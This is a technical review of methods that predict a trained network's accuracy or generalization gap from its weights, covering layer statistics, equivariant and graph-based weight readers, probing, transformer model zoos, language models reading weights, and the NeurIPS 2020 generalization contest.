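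The relation between the statistics and accuracy is far from linear. With the same 56 features, the logit-linear model had an R² of 0.920 on MNIST but only 0.727 on CIFAR-10. The neural network's R² was within 0.004 of the boosted trees' on every dataset.

Predicting accuracy from the 56 statistics gave a squared error 4 to 12 times smaller than predicting it from the hyperparameters. If the training data and random seed are fixed, the hyperparameters fully determine the trained weights and therefore the accuracy, so a perfect regressor could predict equally well from either. But a regressor that starts from the hyperparameters has to learn from 15,000 examples how 86 epochs of training turn out, while the weights are already the result of that training. Unterthiner and colleagues write that adding hyperparameters to the full list of weights brought no improvement, though their results show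 R² rising slightly on every dataset, for example from 0.970 to 0.979 on CIFAR-10.

The failed networks make these R² values easier to reach. Suppose half of a collection has an accuracy of 10% and the other half is spread evenly between 25% and 45%. A predictor that only told the halves apart and gave each network its half's average accuracy would have an R² of 0.90. Its Kendall's τ would be only about 0.5 if it ordered the networks within each half at random. The predictor using the 56 statistics had a τ between 0.85 and 0.93, so it must also be ordering networks within the groups.

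Later work supports this. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) applied the statistics predictor to small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and scored it only on networks above an accuracy threshold, which was raised in steps. As the threshold rose, τ fell only from 0.881 to 0.856 on MNIST, and from 0.841 to 0.812 on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) reran the predictor on the Small CNN Zoo and got a τ of 0.915 for CIFAR-10 and 0.843 for SVHN, close to the original 0.93 and 0.85. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) reports a τ of 0.884 for recurrent networks.

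### Why 56 statistics beat 4,970 weights

The statistics are computed from the weights, so they contain no information that the weights lack, and their advantage over the raw weights must come from the limits of the regressors. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest two such limits. Finding a quartile requires sorting the weights, which boosted trees and small neural networks presumably can't learn to do. A regression with thousands of features also generally needs more examples than one with 56.

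The order of the filters is probably another obstacle for a regressor on raw weights. Swapping two filters in a layer, along with the matching inputs to the next layer, gives a network that computes the same function. With 16 filters in each of three layers, every network in the zoo has $(16!)^3$, or about 10⁴⁰, equivalent versions. They all have the same 56 statistics, but their lists of weights differ, and the regressor would have to learn that these differences don't matter.

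It is therefore surprising that raw weights did so well. Shared random seeds may be part of the reason. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) trained 27 new collections totalling some 50,000 networks. In some collections, every hyperparameter setting used the same ten seeds, while in others each network had its own seed. On small MNIST networks, a linear regression on raw weights predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.67 when the seeds were shared and −0.11 when they were not. With layer statistics, R² was 0.70 and 0.69, respectively.

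Networks that share a seed and an initialization method start from the same weights, so weights at the same position in the list tend to play similar roles across networks. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) reports that the Small CNN Zoo used a single fixed seed and that its weights form visible clusters by initialization method. The zoo's R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for raw weights might therefore be much lower with random seeds, but the result for the 56 statistics doesn't have this weakness.

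### Transfer to other datasets and architectures

Unterthiner and colleagues were more interested in properties that hold across datasets and architectures than in high scores on one collection, so they applied each predictor, without refitting, to the networks trained on the other three datasets. The table gives the resulting τ values.

| Fitted on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
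| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Even the lowest value, 0.60 from SVHN to MNIST, means that the predictor put about 80% of pairs in the right order. Its training data included no networks trained on handwritten digits, and the researchers' only step to make the datasets alike was to scale all pixels to the same range. But the SVHN and MNIST networks had the same architecture and ranges of hyperparameters, and their training could fail in the same ways. Some of the predictor's success probably comes from recognizing failed networks, which may look similar whatever images they were trained on.

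τ also fell when a predictor was scored on networks of a different size from those it was fitted on. Unterthiner and colleagues trained 10,000 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on SVHN, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 units per hidden layer. Predictors fitted and scored on the same dataset and width had a τ of at least 0.905. A predictor fitted on CIFAR-10 networks of width 8 had a τ of 0.76 at width 16, 0.65 at width 32 and 0.56 at width 64. Across all transfers between widths and datasets, τ ranged from 0.46 to 0.81.

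The hardest test used the 216 CIFAR-10 ResNets from DEMOGEN, the collection built for the margin experiments. These networks are deeper, take colour images as input and can overfit, and the best have 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy. Most of the 56 statistics have no counterpart in a 32-layer network, so Unterthiner and colleagues used the 14 statistics of the final layer, which do. They fitted boosted trees to these 14 on the small CIFAR-10 networks and used the trees to rank the ResNets.

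| τ between | Width ×1 | Width ×2 | Width ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and test accuracy | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Prediction and training accuracy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Training accuracy and test accuracy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The predictor ranks the ResNets better than chance, even though they are very different from the networks it was fitted on. But it has little practical use here, because training accuracy alone ranks test accuracy much better at every width, and anyone who trains a network can record it without extra work.

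### The training-accuracy shortcut

At all three widths, the prediction agrees better with training accuracy than with test accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues take this as a hint that the predictor uses training accuracy as a shortcut. In the Small CNN Zoo the two accuracies are nearly equal, so a regression fitted to test accuracy is in effect also fitted to training accuracy, and no score on the zoo could show which of the two it has learned. The ResNets overfit, so they can separate the two, at least roughly. The differences of 0.02 and 0.03 at the smaller widths mean little, because there are only 72 ResNets per width and many of these are copies with different seeds. The main evidence is the difference of 0.18 at the largest width, where training accuracy is the poorest guide to test accuracy.

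A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose the prediction were related to test accuracy only through training accuracy, and the three quantities followed a joint normal distribution. Each τ would then correspond to a Pearson correlation of $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, and the correlation between prediction and test accuracy would be the product of their correlations with training accuracy. Under these assumptions, the expected τ values between prediction and test accuracy are 0.29, 0.56 and 0.41 for the three widths. The measured values are 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32, which give no evidence that the predictor picked up information about test accuracy beyond what training accuracy provides.

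Weight statistics could predict training accuracy simply because weights move away from their starting values during training. Some of the collections in *Model Zoos* vary only the seed and include snapshots of each network after every epoch. Layer statistics predicted the accuracy of these snapshots with an R² between 0.91 and 0.99, and the number of epochs completed with an R² of at least 0.91. In most of these collections, the finished networks differ by only about a point in accuracy, so nearly all the variation comes from how far training has progressed. *Hyper-Representations* reports a strong correlation between accuracy and the mean of the weights when only the seed varies, and a considerably weaker one when hyperparameters vary too. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, found that statistics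 of this kind were the best features for forecasting accuracy five epochs ahead.

Unterthiner and colleagues write that the zoo may give insight into how networks train, but is less likely to lead directly to a deeper understanding of generalization. Learning about generalization would require predicting the generalization gap, which three later papers did using linear regressions on layer statistics.

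| Networks | R² for accuracy | R² for gap |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN Zoo, four datasets (2021) | 0.79–0.83 | 0.24–0.42 |
| CNNs with varied hyperparameters, 16 collections (2022) | 0.69–0.91 | 0.09–0.47 |
| ResNet-18s of varied width, four datasets (2025) | 0.54–0.92 | 0.53–0.67 |

The first row comes from *Hyper-Representations*, whose regressions also included snapshots taken during training. Its scores for predicting accuracy are lower than the original ones mainly because a linear model can't capture the relation, as the logit-linear results had already shown. On all four datasets, the gap was much harder to predict than accuracy. When the researchers applied a gap predictor to networks trained on a different dataset, τ ranged from −0.04 to 0.36 and averaged 0.14, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 for accuracy.

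The weights may still contain information about the gap despite these low scores. Gaps in the Small CNN Zoo are tiny, so sampling error in the measured accuracies could account for a good part of how much the gap differs between networks.

The ResNet-18 collections are a fairer test because they deliberately include overfitted networks. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, varied the width of an 18-layer ResNet together with either its batch size (the number of examples per training step) or its learning rate. Weight statistics predicted the gap moderately well, with an R² of 0.53 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 to 0.67 on the other three datasets. But only two settings varied in each collection, and width affects both the typical size of a weight and the tendency to overfit, so a regression could do fairly well by inferring the width from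 the weights. Each setting also has three networks with different seeds. Unless the split kept these together, the leak that Unterthiner and colleagues found in the margin experiments could have raised the scores here too.

### Same prediction, different function

Unterthiner and colleagues also changed the weights of 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks and measured how this affected the accuracy predicted by the boosted trees fitted to all 4,970 weights. Randomly shuffling the weights within each of the three convolutional layers, without mixing biases with other weights, changed the predicted accuracy by 1.3 points on average. Such a shuffle scrambles every filter, so the actual accuracy of a network that had reached 50% would almost certainly drop to about 10%. A predictor based on the 56 statistics would give the same prediction as before, because shuffling within a layer leaves every statistic unchanged.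 Shuffling the final layer changed the boosted trees' prediction by 5.9 points.

They also multiplied all the weights by a constant, reasoning that this leaves a ReLU network's answers unchanged. Factors from 2 to 100 changed the predicted accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and a factor of 0.1 changed it by 11. These figures are hard to interpret because the reasoning holds exactly only for networks without biases, and about half the networks in the zoo use tanh instead of ReLU.

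*Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) ran a cleaner version of this test on the ReLU networks in the zoo. It reordered the units, multiplied the weights leading into each unit by a factor, and divided by the same factor in the next layer, so every network's outputs stayed the same. As the rescaling became more extreme, with factors of up to a million, the statistics predictor's τ dropped significantly. Reordering doesn't affect the statistics, so the rescaling must have caused the drop.

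These tests don't cast doubt on the predictor's scores for ordinary networks, which haven't been shuffled or rescaled by a million after training. But they do show that the predictor relies on patterns that training usually leaves in the weights, so it can predict a network's accuracy correctly without detecting what the network computes.

### The search for a readable rule

If seven numbers per group of weights are enough for a good prediction, there might be a simple rule behind it. Unterthiner and colleagues looked for one by counting how often the boosted trees used each feature, testing features one at a time, and fitting a lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. None of these methods gave a clear and consistent signal. The trees fitted to raw weights did rely heavily on the final layer, and slightly more on its biases than on its other weights.

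They then inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand and noticed that accuracy often correlated with the range of the biases (the largest minus the smallest) in the first and last layers. Plotting the two ranges against each other separates good networks from bad ones surprisingly well. Most networks trained with SGD lie along a line in this plot and perform worse than the others. Networks trained with Adam or RMSProp form two groups, one with high accuracy and one close to chance. The largest bias in the final layer is below 0.1 in every network of the group close to chance and above 0.1 in all the others.

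Unterthiner and colleagues attach no significance to this observation and call such patterns "symptoms" whose cause they don't know. One possible cause is that the bad networks are dead, meaning their hidden layers have stopped responding to the image. All biases in the zoo start at zero. If nothing useful reaches the final layer, training can only make its biases reflect how common each class is. The ten classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so the biases should stay close together. This explanation would be easy to check on SVHN, where the largest class makes up 19% of the images. In a dead network trained on SVHN, the bias for that class should end up about $\ln(0.19/0.10) = 0.64$ above the bias for a class with a 10% share. The cutoff of 0.1 would then no longer separate dead networks from working ones.

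## Neural networks trained to read other networks' weights

The 56 summary statistics contain no information about which weight connects which units. Since 2023, several groups have tried to use that information by training a neural network that takes all of another network's weights as input. Below, "reader" means the trained predictor, and "target" means the network it examines.

### Many lists of weights, one function

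A reader's main difficulty is the one that regressions on raw weights already faced: very different lists of weights can describe the same network. Take a target with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\,3x) + 5\max(0,\,-x)$$

Suppose a network has two hidden units, with incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 5). Swapping the units changes these to (−1, 3) and (5, 2). The network still computes the same function, because its output sums the same two terms in the opposite order. But a regression with one coefficient per position will usually make different predictions for the two lists of weights.

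The filters in a single layer of 16 can be ordered in 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, ways. One remedy is to train the weight-reading network on randomly reordered copies of each target network, but training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* tested this remedy on target networks that each store one picture of a handwritten digit. Given a pixel's coordinates, a target returns its brightness. The reader had to identify the digit from the target's weights. An ordinary network got 14.5% right, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and training on reordered copies raised this only to 21.0%. A reader designed so that its output could not depend on the order got more than 92%.

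### Layers that respect the symmetry

That reader consists of layers that transform every weight of the target in the same way. Let $W^{(i)}_{jk}$ be the weight in layer $i$ that connects unit $k$ of the previous layer to unit $j$. Leaving out biases, the new value is

$$H(W)^{(i)}_{jk} = \sum_s a^{i,s}\, W^{(s)}_{\star\star} + b^{i,i}\, W^{(i)}_{\star k} + b^{i,i-1}\, W^{(i-1)}_{k\star} + c^{i,i}\, W^{(i)}_{j\star} + c^{i,i+1}\, W^{(i+1)}_{\star j} + d^{i}\, W^{(i)}_{jk}$$

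where a star means a sum over that position. The terms with $a$ use the total of all weights in each layer. Those with $b$ use the weights leaving and entering unit $k$, those with $c$ use the weights entering and leaving unit $j$, and the last term uses the weight itself.

Training adjusts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which depend on the layer but not on $j$ or $k$. Swapping two units of the target swaps their new values and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. After several such layers, the reader network sums over all units, which removes their order, and a small ordinary network predicts accuracy from the sums.

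The paper proves that every linear layer with this symmetry has this form. The symmetry greatly reduces the number of coefficients compared with an unrestricted linear map. For a fully connected target with four layers of weights, the formula has 34 coefficients. An unrestricted map on the 4,970 weights of a network in the Small CNN Zoo, the collection behind the 56 statistics, would have almost 25 million.

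As written, the formula also wrongly treats input and output units as interchangeable. Each output, for example, always stands for the same class. A version that treats only hidden units as interchangeable did better on the zoo's grayscale CIFAR-10 networks (CIFAR-10-GS), with a Kendall's τ of 0.934, against 0.922 for the simpler version and 0.915 for the statistics. The better version put 96.7% of pairs in the right order, compared with 95.8% for the statistics, a far smaller gain than on the stored digits.

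### Targets as graphs

The coefficients above belong to particular layers, so one reader can handle only one architecture. Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, removed this restriction by turning the network being read into a graph. Each unit or filter becomes a node with its bias, and each connection becomes an edge with its weight. The nodes of a graph have no order, so reordering the hidden units leaves the graph unchanged. Labels on the nodes mark the layer, the activation function, and the identity of each input and output.

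The reader is then a graph neural network or a transformer adapted to graphs. In each round, every node uses the same rule to combine its own numbers with messages from its neighbours. Extra layers or shortcut connections in the network being read only add nodes and edges to the graph.

Kofinas and colleagues trained 2,800 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and called the collection CNN Wild Park. The networks have two to five layers with 4 to 32 filters per layer, and they vary in filter size (three options), activation function (six options) and shortcuts. They saved each network repeatedly during training, which gave 117,241 snapshots, about 42 per network. On these snapshots, the graph transformer had a τ of 0.817, compared with 0.719 for layer statistics.

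Kofinas and colleagues conclude that the architecture holds crucial information and that the weights alone seem insufficient. Much of the graph transformer's lead over the statistics predictor may come specifically from its labels for six activation functions, which the statistics predictor never had. When they removed these labels, the transformer fell to 0.728, almost level with the statistics predictor. A fairer baseline would have given the statistics predictor the same information. The graph neural network depended on the labels less, falling from 0.804 to 0.778.

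*Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in how such readers process deep targets. Suppose a target has two layers of one unit each, with weights 3 and 5 and biases 2 and 1. Ignoring activation functions, it computes 1 + 5(2 + 3x). All nodes in the graph update at once, so after one round the second node has already mixed its bias with the first node's bias, giving 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. In the next round it adds 5(2 + 3x) to 11 instead of to 1, so the result is 10 too high. The reader can't easily correct this, because the original bias can't be recovered from the number 11 alone.

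Their alternative updates one layer at a time, in the order in which the target would process an image, so it more closely imitates running the target. They trained both kinds of reader to reproduce the activations of 1,000 random three-layer networks and tested them on 500 others. The older design was accurate only for the first layer, while the new one was accurate for all three. On CNN Wild Park, the new design raised τ from 0.817 to 0.874 with about the same number of parameters.

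### Running the target on chosen inputs

If imitating a run helps, one could simply run the target. This is called probing. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, compare it to the analysis of unknown software, where analysts can either study the code or execute it and watch what it does. A probing reader feeds the target $k$ fixed inputs, the probes $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and predicts accuracy from the outputs:

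$$\hat y = C\big(f(p_1), f(p_2), \dots, f(p_k)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the target and $C$ is a small network. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels of the probes together with the weights of $C$. Reordering hidden units does not change the outputs, so the symmetry problem does not arise.

Plain probing with 64 images had a τ of 0.885 on CNN Wild Park. Kahana and colleagues also gave the graph transformer 64 probes in addition to the weights, which raised its τ from 0.817 to 0.888. That is only 0.003 higher than plain probing, so the weights added almost nothing to what the outputs already provided.

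Random synthetic images of overlapping shapes, which look nothing like CIFAR-10, worked about as well as the learned probes. Kahana and colleagues suspected overfitting, so they restricted the probes by producing all of them with one shared generator, a stack of convolutional layers without activation functions. With this method, called ProbeGen, τ rose to 0.932 with 128 probes and was 0.926 with only 16. ProbeGen also needed about 28 times less computation than the graph transformer on CIFAR-10-GS.

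In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of the hidden layers as well. Their reader, HiddenProbe, lists each hidden unit's responses to all the probes and treats the units of a layer as an unordered set. The table combines the values they collected from earlier papers with their own results. The entropy row comes from Kahana and colleagues.

| Reader | What it receives | CIFAR-10-GS | SVHN-GS | CNN Wild Park |
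|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (56 in the zoo) | weights | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.719 |
| Ordinary network | weights | 0.880 | 0.809 | – |
| Equivariant layers, hidden units only | weights | 0.934 | 0.931 | – |
| Graph transformer | weights, activation functions | 0.935 | 0.872 | 0.817 |
| Layer-by-layer graph | weights, architecture | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| Graph transformer, 128 probes | weights, responses | 0.938 | – | 0.885 |
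| Plain probing, 128 probes | outputs | 0.936 | – | 0.889 |
| Entropy of outputs only | outputs | – | – | 0.877 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | outputs | 0.957 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| HiddenProbe, 128 probes | outputs, hidden responses | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.940 |

SVHN-GS contains the zoo's networks trained on grayscale images of house numbers. The 0.931 that equivariant layers score there is odd, since the same reader is unremarkable on CIFAR-10-GS and most later designs stay below 0.88. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the result but don't explain it.

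### Is probing still reading weights?

A reader that receives only the targets' outputs measures their behaviour. Training it requires the targets' weights, because gradients have to pass through the targets to reach the probes. Once trained, as Kahana and colleagues point out, the reader works on a network available only through an online interface. The probes resemble a test set, except that they need no labels and need not look like the target's data.

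Sarangi and colleagues' comparison doesn't include measuring accuracy on a small test set, but a rough calculation can estimate how well that would work. The errors and R² of the 56-statistic predictor imply that accuracies on CIFAR-10-GS have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The calculation also assumes that accuracies and measurement errors are normally distributed, that errors are independent between networks, and that a typical accuracy is 30%. Measuring accuracy on 128 labeled images would then rank the networks with a τ of about 0.79, and matching ProbeGen's 0.957 would take around 3,000 images. Probes are therefore much more informative than the same number of test images, but only after someone has trained 15,000 networks and measured each of them on a full test set. By the same calculation, sampling error in the measured accuracies limits even a perfect predictor to a τ of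 roughly 0.975, which leaves HiddenProbe little room to improve on this benchmark.

With hidden responses, the distinction between behaviour and weights becomes less clear. Consider a fully connected layer with an invertible activation function $\sigma$, such as tanh. Its weights and biases satisfy

$$\sigma^{-1}\big(x_i(p)\big) = W_i\, x_{i-1}(p) + b_i$$

for every probe $p$, where $x_i(p)$ is the list of responses at layer $i$. If the layer has 16 inputs, each unit has 17 unknown numbers, and 17 suitable probes give enough linear equations to solve for them. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost all such networks, one probe more than the width of the widest layer (counting the input) is enough to recover every weight.

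If a network has $q$ weights and its activation functions are smooth in a strong sense, its final outputs on $2q+1$ generic probes are enough to identify its function. For a tanh network in the Small CNN Zoo, that is 9,941 probes. No finite number is enough for ReLU networks, because two such networks can agree at every probe and differ in a narrow spike between probes. These theorems imply that suitable readers exist for any property that varies continuously with the target's function. They don't guarantee that training will find one from 12,000 examples, and practical readers use far fewer probes than the output-only theorem requires.

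### Collections of transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than convolutional networks. Their attention layers compare parts of the input, such as words, using two weight matrices called queries and keys, and only the product of these matrices affects the result. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight therefore leaves the output unchanged. More generally, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix can be offset by a change to the keys, so every transformer has infinitely many equivalent versions. The same holds for another pair of matrices, the values and outputs. An attention layer also contains several copies of this mechanism, called heads, whose order is arbitrary. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* proves that, under mild conditions, these are an attention layer's only symmetries, and builds a reader that accounts for them.

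The same paper released the Small Transformer Zoo. According to *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026), the zoo contains 62,756 transformers that classify MNIST digits and 63,796 that sort AG News articles by topic. The networks are tiny, with two transformer blocks each. The table gives the τ that Sarangi and colleagues report for all of the networks and for those above 80% accuracy.

| Reader | MNIST, all | MNIST, above 80% | AG News, all | AG News, above 80% |
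|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| Ordinary network on all weights | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| Equivariant reader (2024) | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Quasi-equivariant reader (2026) | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| ProbeGen, 256 probes | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.855 |
| HiddenProbe, 256 probes | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.901 |

Here both equivariant readers, which use the weights, beat ProbeGen, which uses only outputs. On the convolutional networks, an equivariant reader beat ProbeGen only on SVHN-GS. Among the better MNIST transformers, ProbeGen scores slightly below the layer statistics. Either the weights contain information about good transformers that 256 outputs don't reveal, or training failed to find good probes. HiddenProbe's lead fits both explanations, since its hidden responses carry more information per probe.

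The Tiny RNN Zoo is a collection of 10,000 recurrent networks that complete sums character by character. In *Universal Neural Functionals*, an equivariant network that reads their weights ranked them by success rate significantly better than a predictor using layer statistics.

### Unseen runs, not unseen families

All the scores above were measured on networks held out from the predictor's training, but these were similar to the training networks. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) describes the usual procedure for CIFAR-10-GS and SVHN-GS. Of the 30,000 networks trained on each dataset, 12,000 are used to train the predictor, 3,000 to choose its settings, and the rest to test it. All the networks have the same architecture, and the hyperparameters of the training and test networks come from the same ranges.

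The networks in CNN Wild Park vary in architecture, but Kofinas and colleagues split them by training run. All snapshots of one network stay on the same side of the split, which prevents the reader from matching a test network to a near-copy in its training set. They did not reserve any type of architecture for testing, such as all networks with five layers or all those with shortcuts. A test network may have a new combination of features, but the reader was probably trained on many examples of each feature, and every network learned the same dataset. A high τ on CNN Wild Park therefore shows that one reader can handle a mixture of architectures it was trained on, but does not show whether it would work on a held-out model family.

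| Collection | What varies among the networks | What is new in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-GS, SVHN-GS | hyperparameters | training runs |
| CNN Wild Park | architecture, length of training | training runs |
| Small Transformer Zoo | training settings, within each task | individual networks |

Kofinas, Kahana, Wu, Sarangi and their colleagues all trained and tested their accuracy predictors within a single collection of networks. Unterthiner and colleagues measured how well predictors based on simple layer statistics transfer between datasets, but it is unknown whether the newer predictors would transfer better or worse. Because they are more flexible, they could learn regularities that hold more widely, or peculiarities of one collection that the statistics average out.

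Probing also requires inputs and outputs to have the same meaning for every target network, as Kahana and colleagues note. If the third output stands for "bird" in one network and "truck" in another, or if the number of classes differs, the reader's input no longer has a consistent format. An equivariant reader with fixed layers can't accept a target with an extra layer. Graph readers are the most flexible about architecture, which makes the lack of a test on unseen architectures more surprising.

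### What the readers have revealed about generalization

*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* describes the purpose of this work as studying generalization from data, to "ultimately identify useful patterns from the weights". Its experiments measure how well the readers rank networks but don't extract any such pattern. A reader with a million parameters is also much harder to inspect than 56 statistics, and attempts to find a simple rule even in those statistics had failed.

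The most concrete finding comes from probing. Kahana and colleagues sorted networks by accuracy and looked at their outputs on the learned probes. Accurate networks gave one class most of the probability, while inaccurate ones spread it more evenly. The standard measure of this spread is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability given to class $c$. With ten classes, entropy is 2.30 if all are equally likely. If one class has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine share the rest equally, it is 0.54. Kahana and colleagues then trained a reader that received only the entropy for each probe. It had a τ of 0.877 on CNN Wild Park, slightly above the best reader that used weights and architecture without running the target.

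The probes have no correct labels, so this reader ranks networks by their confidence about meaningless images. Confidence probably predicts test accuracy because it grows during training, and CNN Wild Park consists of snapshots from different stages of training. If so, the reader mostly detects how far training has progressed, as weight statistics also seem to. It would then fail on the networks that make generalization puzzling, such as those that have memorized random labels. These networks are presumably confident too, but their test accuracy is no better than chance. CNN Wild Park was not built to include them.

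Layer statistics identified the digit stored in a target network only 39.8% of the time, while ProbeGen did so 98.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10-GS, where the task was to rank networks from the Small CNN Zoo, their τ values were 0.914 and 0.957. Ranking these networks evidently requires much less information about what a network computes than identifying a stored digit does, which limits what we can learn about generalization from even an excellent score on the Zoo.

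All these readers also predict test accuracy rather than the generalization gap. On the Small CNN Zoo, they could therefore be using the same training-accuracy shortcut as predictors based on weight statistics. Better readers have made the predictions more precise but have not ruled out this shortcut.

### Language models as readers

In 2026, researchers began giving raw weights to general-purpose language models, which might explain their conclusions in words. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the game that a small network had learned to play. GPT-6 Astra could not determine which of two language models was sycophantic from their weights alone, but it could after inspecting their attention patterns. Another project, Weight Oracles, fine-tuned language models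 to read weights and let them use external code for some calculations. The fine-tuned models reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers.

In November 2026, Ahmed tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without fine-tuning or tools, could tell from a network's weights what the network had learned. The test used convolutional networks with about 125,000 weights, trained on five image datasets. Each prompt listed all of a network's weights as text, rounded to three decimals. Most results come from single runs.

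The model was good at local arithmetic. For networks Ahmed stopped after three training steps, it correctly estimated the number of steps as about three from the running averages in the batch normalization layers. The software Ahmed used keeps 90% of the old average at each step by default, so 0.9³, or 73%, of the starting value remains after three. The model also identified that the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network separates outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 (the vehicles) from the other six (the animals).

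To test whether the model had inferred the classes or memorized their usual order, Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network's accuracy stayed at 82%. The model still found the right group of four outputs, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because its answers followed the standard order. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each array, which reduced accuracy to 8%, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though with 45% confidence instead of 90%. The model also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, and described a 99.6% accurate classifier of satellite images as a network for animal photographs.

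Ahmed concludes that the model combined calculations near the input and output with memorized information about well-known datasets, and found no sign that it traced the computation in between. The prompts were about datasets and classes, not test accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model could rank networks as well as the specialized readers do. But the model's correct estimate of three training steps suggests that it could recognize networks that had barely begun to train.

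## A contest on hidden collections of networks

Researchers tested nearly all the predictors described so far on networks from the same collection they had used to fit them. Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a 2020 contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, prevented this. Contestants submitted programs that scored networks the contestants had never seen, and they received too few networks in advance to fit a predictor.

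### Rules and tasks

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which each submitted program received a trained network and its training images. The program returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. Only the order of the numbers counted, so programs did not have to predict the gap in percentage points. Most entries were therefore generalization measures (called complexity measures in the contest), with no coefficients fitted to a collection of networks.

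The 550 networks were divided into eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Mouton later repeated the margin regression on the same eight collections. Contestants could download Tasks 1 and 2, with 150 networks in total, to debug their programs. Tasks 4 and 5 stayed on the organizers' server and were used for the leaderboard during the development phase. Scores on Tasks 6 to 9 determined the winners.

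Each task paired one dataset with one type of architecture, and its networks differed in settings such as depth, width, dropout, weight decay and batch size. The organizers trained every network to nearly 100% training accuracy or to a fixed loss. They removed the dropout layers and withheld the name of the optimizer, but left depth and width visible.

The final tasks tested new datasets more than new architectures. Photographs of flowers, pets and clothing were new to the contestants, but the networks were of the same two broad types as in the public tasks. The ranking was also separate for each task, so a measure did not need to give comparable numbers on different datasets. The predictors that Yak and colleagues fitted on spirals lost much of their accuracy when they had to do this.

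The organizers mainly wanted to test theories of why networks generalize, and they asked each team to write up the theoretical motivation for its entry. They also welcomed black-box methods with no such motivation. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, point out that none of the top three teams used a measure based on a generalization bound.

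### The conditional mutual information score

The organizers wanted to reward measures that hold information about the gap beyond what the hyperparameters already reveal. Their score starts from pairs of networks within a task. For networks $w$ and $w'$ with gaps $g$ and measure values $\mu$, define two signs:

$$V_g = \operatorname{sgn}\big(g(w)-g(w')\big), \qquad V_\mu = \operatorname{sgn}\big(\mu(w)-\mu(w')\big)$$

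The first shows which network has the larger gap and the second which has the larger measure. If the measure is any good, knowing $V_\mu$ should help in guessing $V_g$. Mutual information quantifies this help. In a group $k$ of networks it is

$$I_k = \sum_{V_g}\sum_{V_\mu} p(V_g,V_\mu)\,\log\frac{p(V_g,V_\mu)}{p(V_g)\,p(V_\mu)}$$

where the probabilities are shares of the pairs in the group. It is zero if the two signs are independent.

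The next step is the conditioning. Choose a set $O$ of hyperparameters, such as depth and batch size, and put networks with the same values of these into the same group. Compute $I_k$ in every group, add up the results, and divide by the total uncertainty about $V_g$:

$$\hat I(O) = \frac{\sum_k I_k}{\sum_k H_k}, \qquad H_k = -\sum_{V_g} p(V_g)\log p(V_g)$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. The score for the task is the smallest value over all choices of $O$, including the empty set, which puts all networks in one group:

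$$J(\mu) = \min_O \hat I(O)$$

The organizers often limited the number of hyperparameters in $O$ to save computation. They averaged $J$ over the tasks, and the published scores are this average multiplied by 100.

Suppose a measure is the number of layers, and deeper networks in the task generalize better. The measure then predicts the gap well over the whole task. But once $O$ includes depth, all networks in a group have the same number of layers, so the measure can't order them and scores zero. Conditioning is meant to remove this kind of success. The VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity that depends only on the architecture, scored 0.00 on both public tasks, which is consistent with this.

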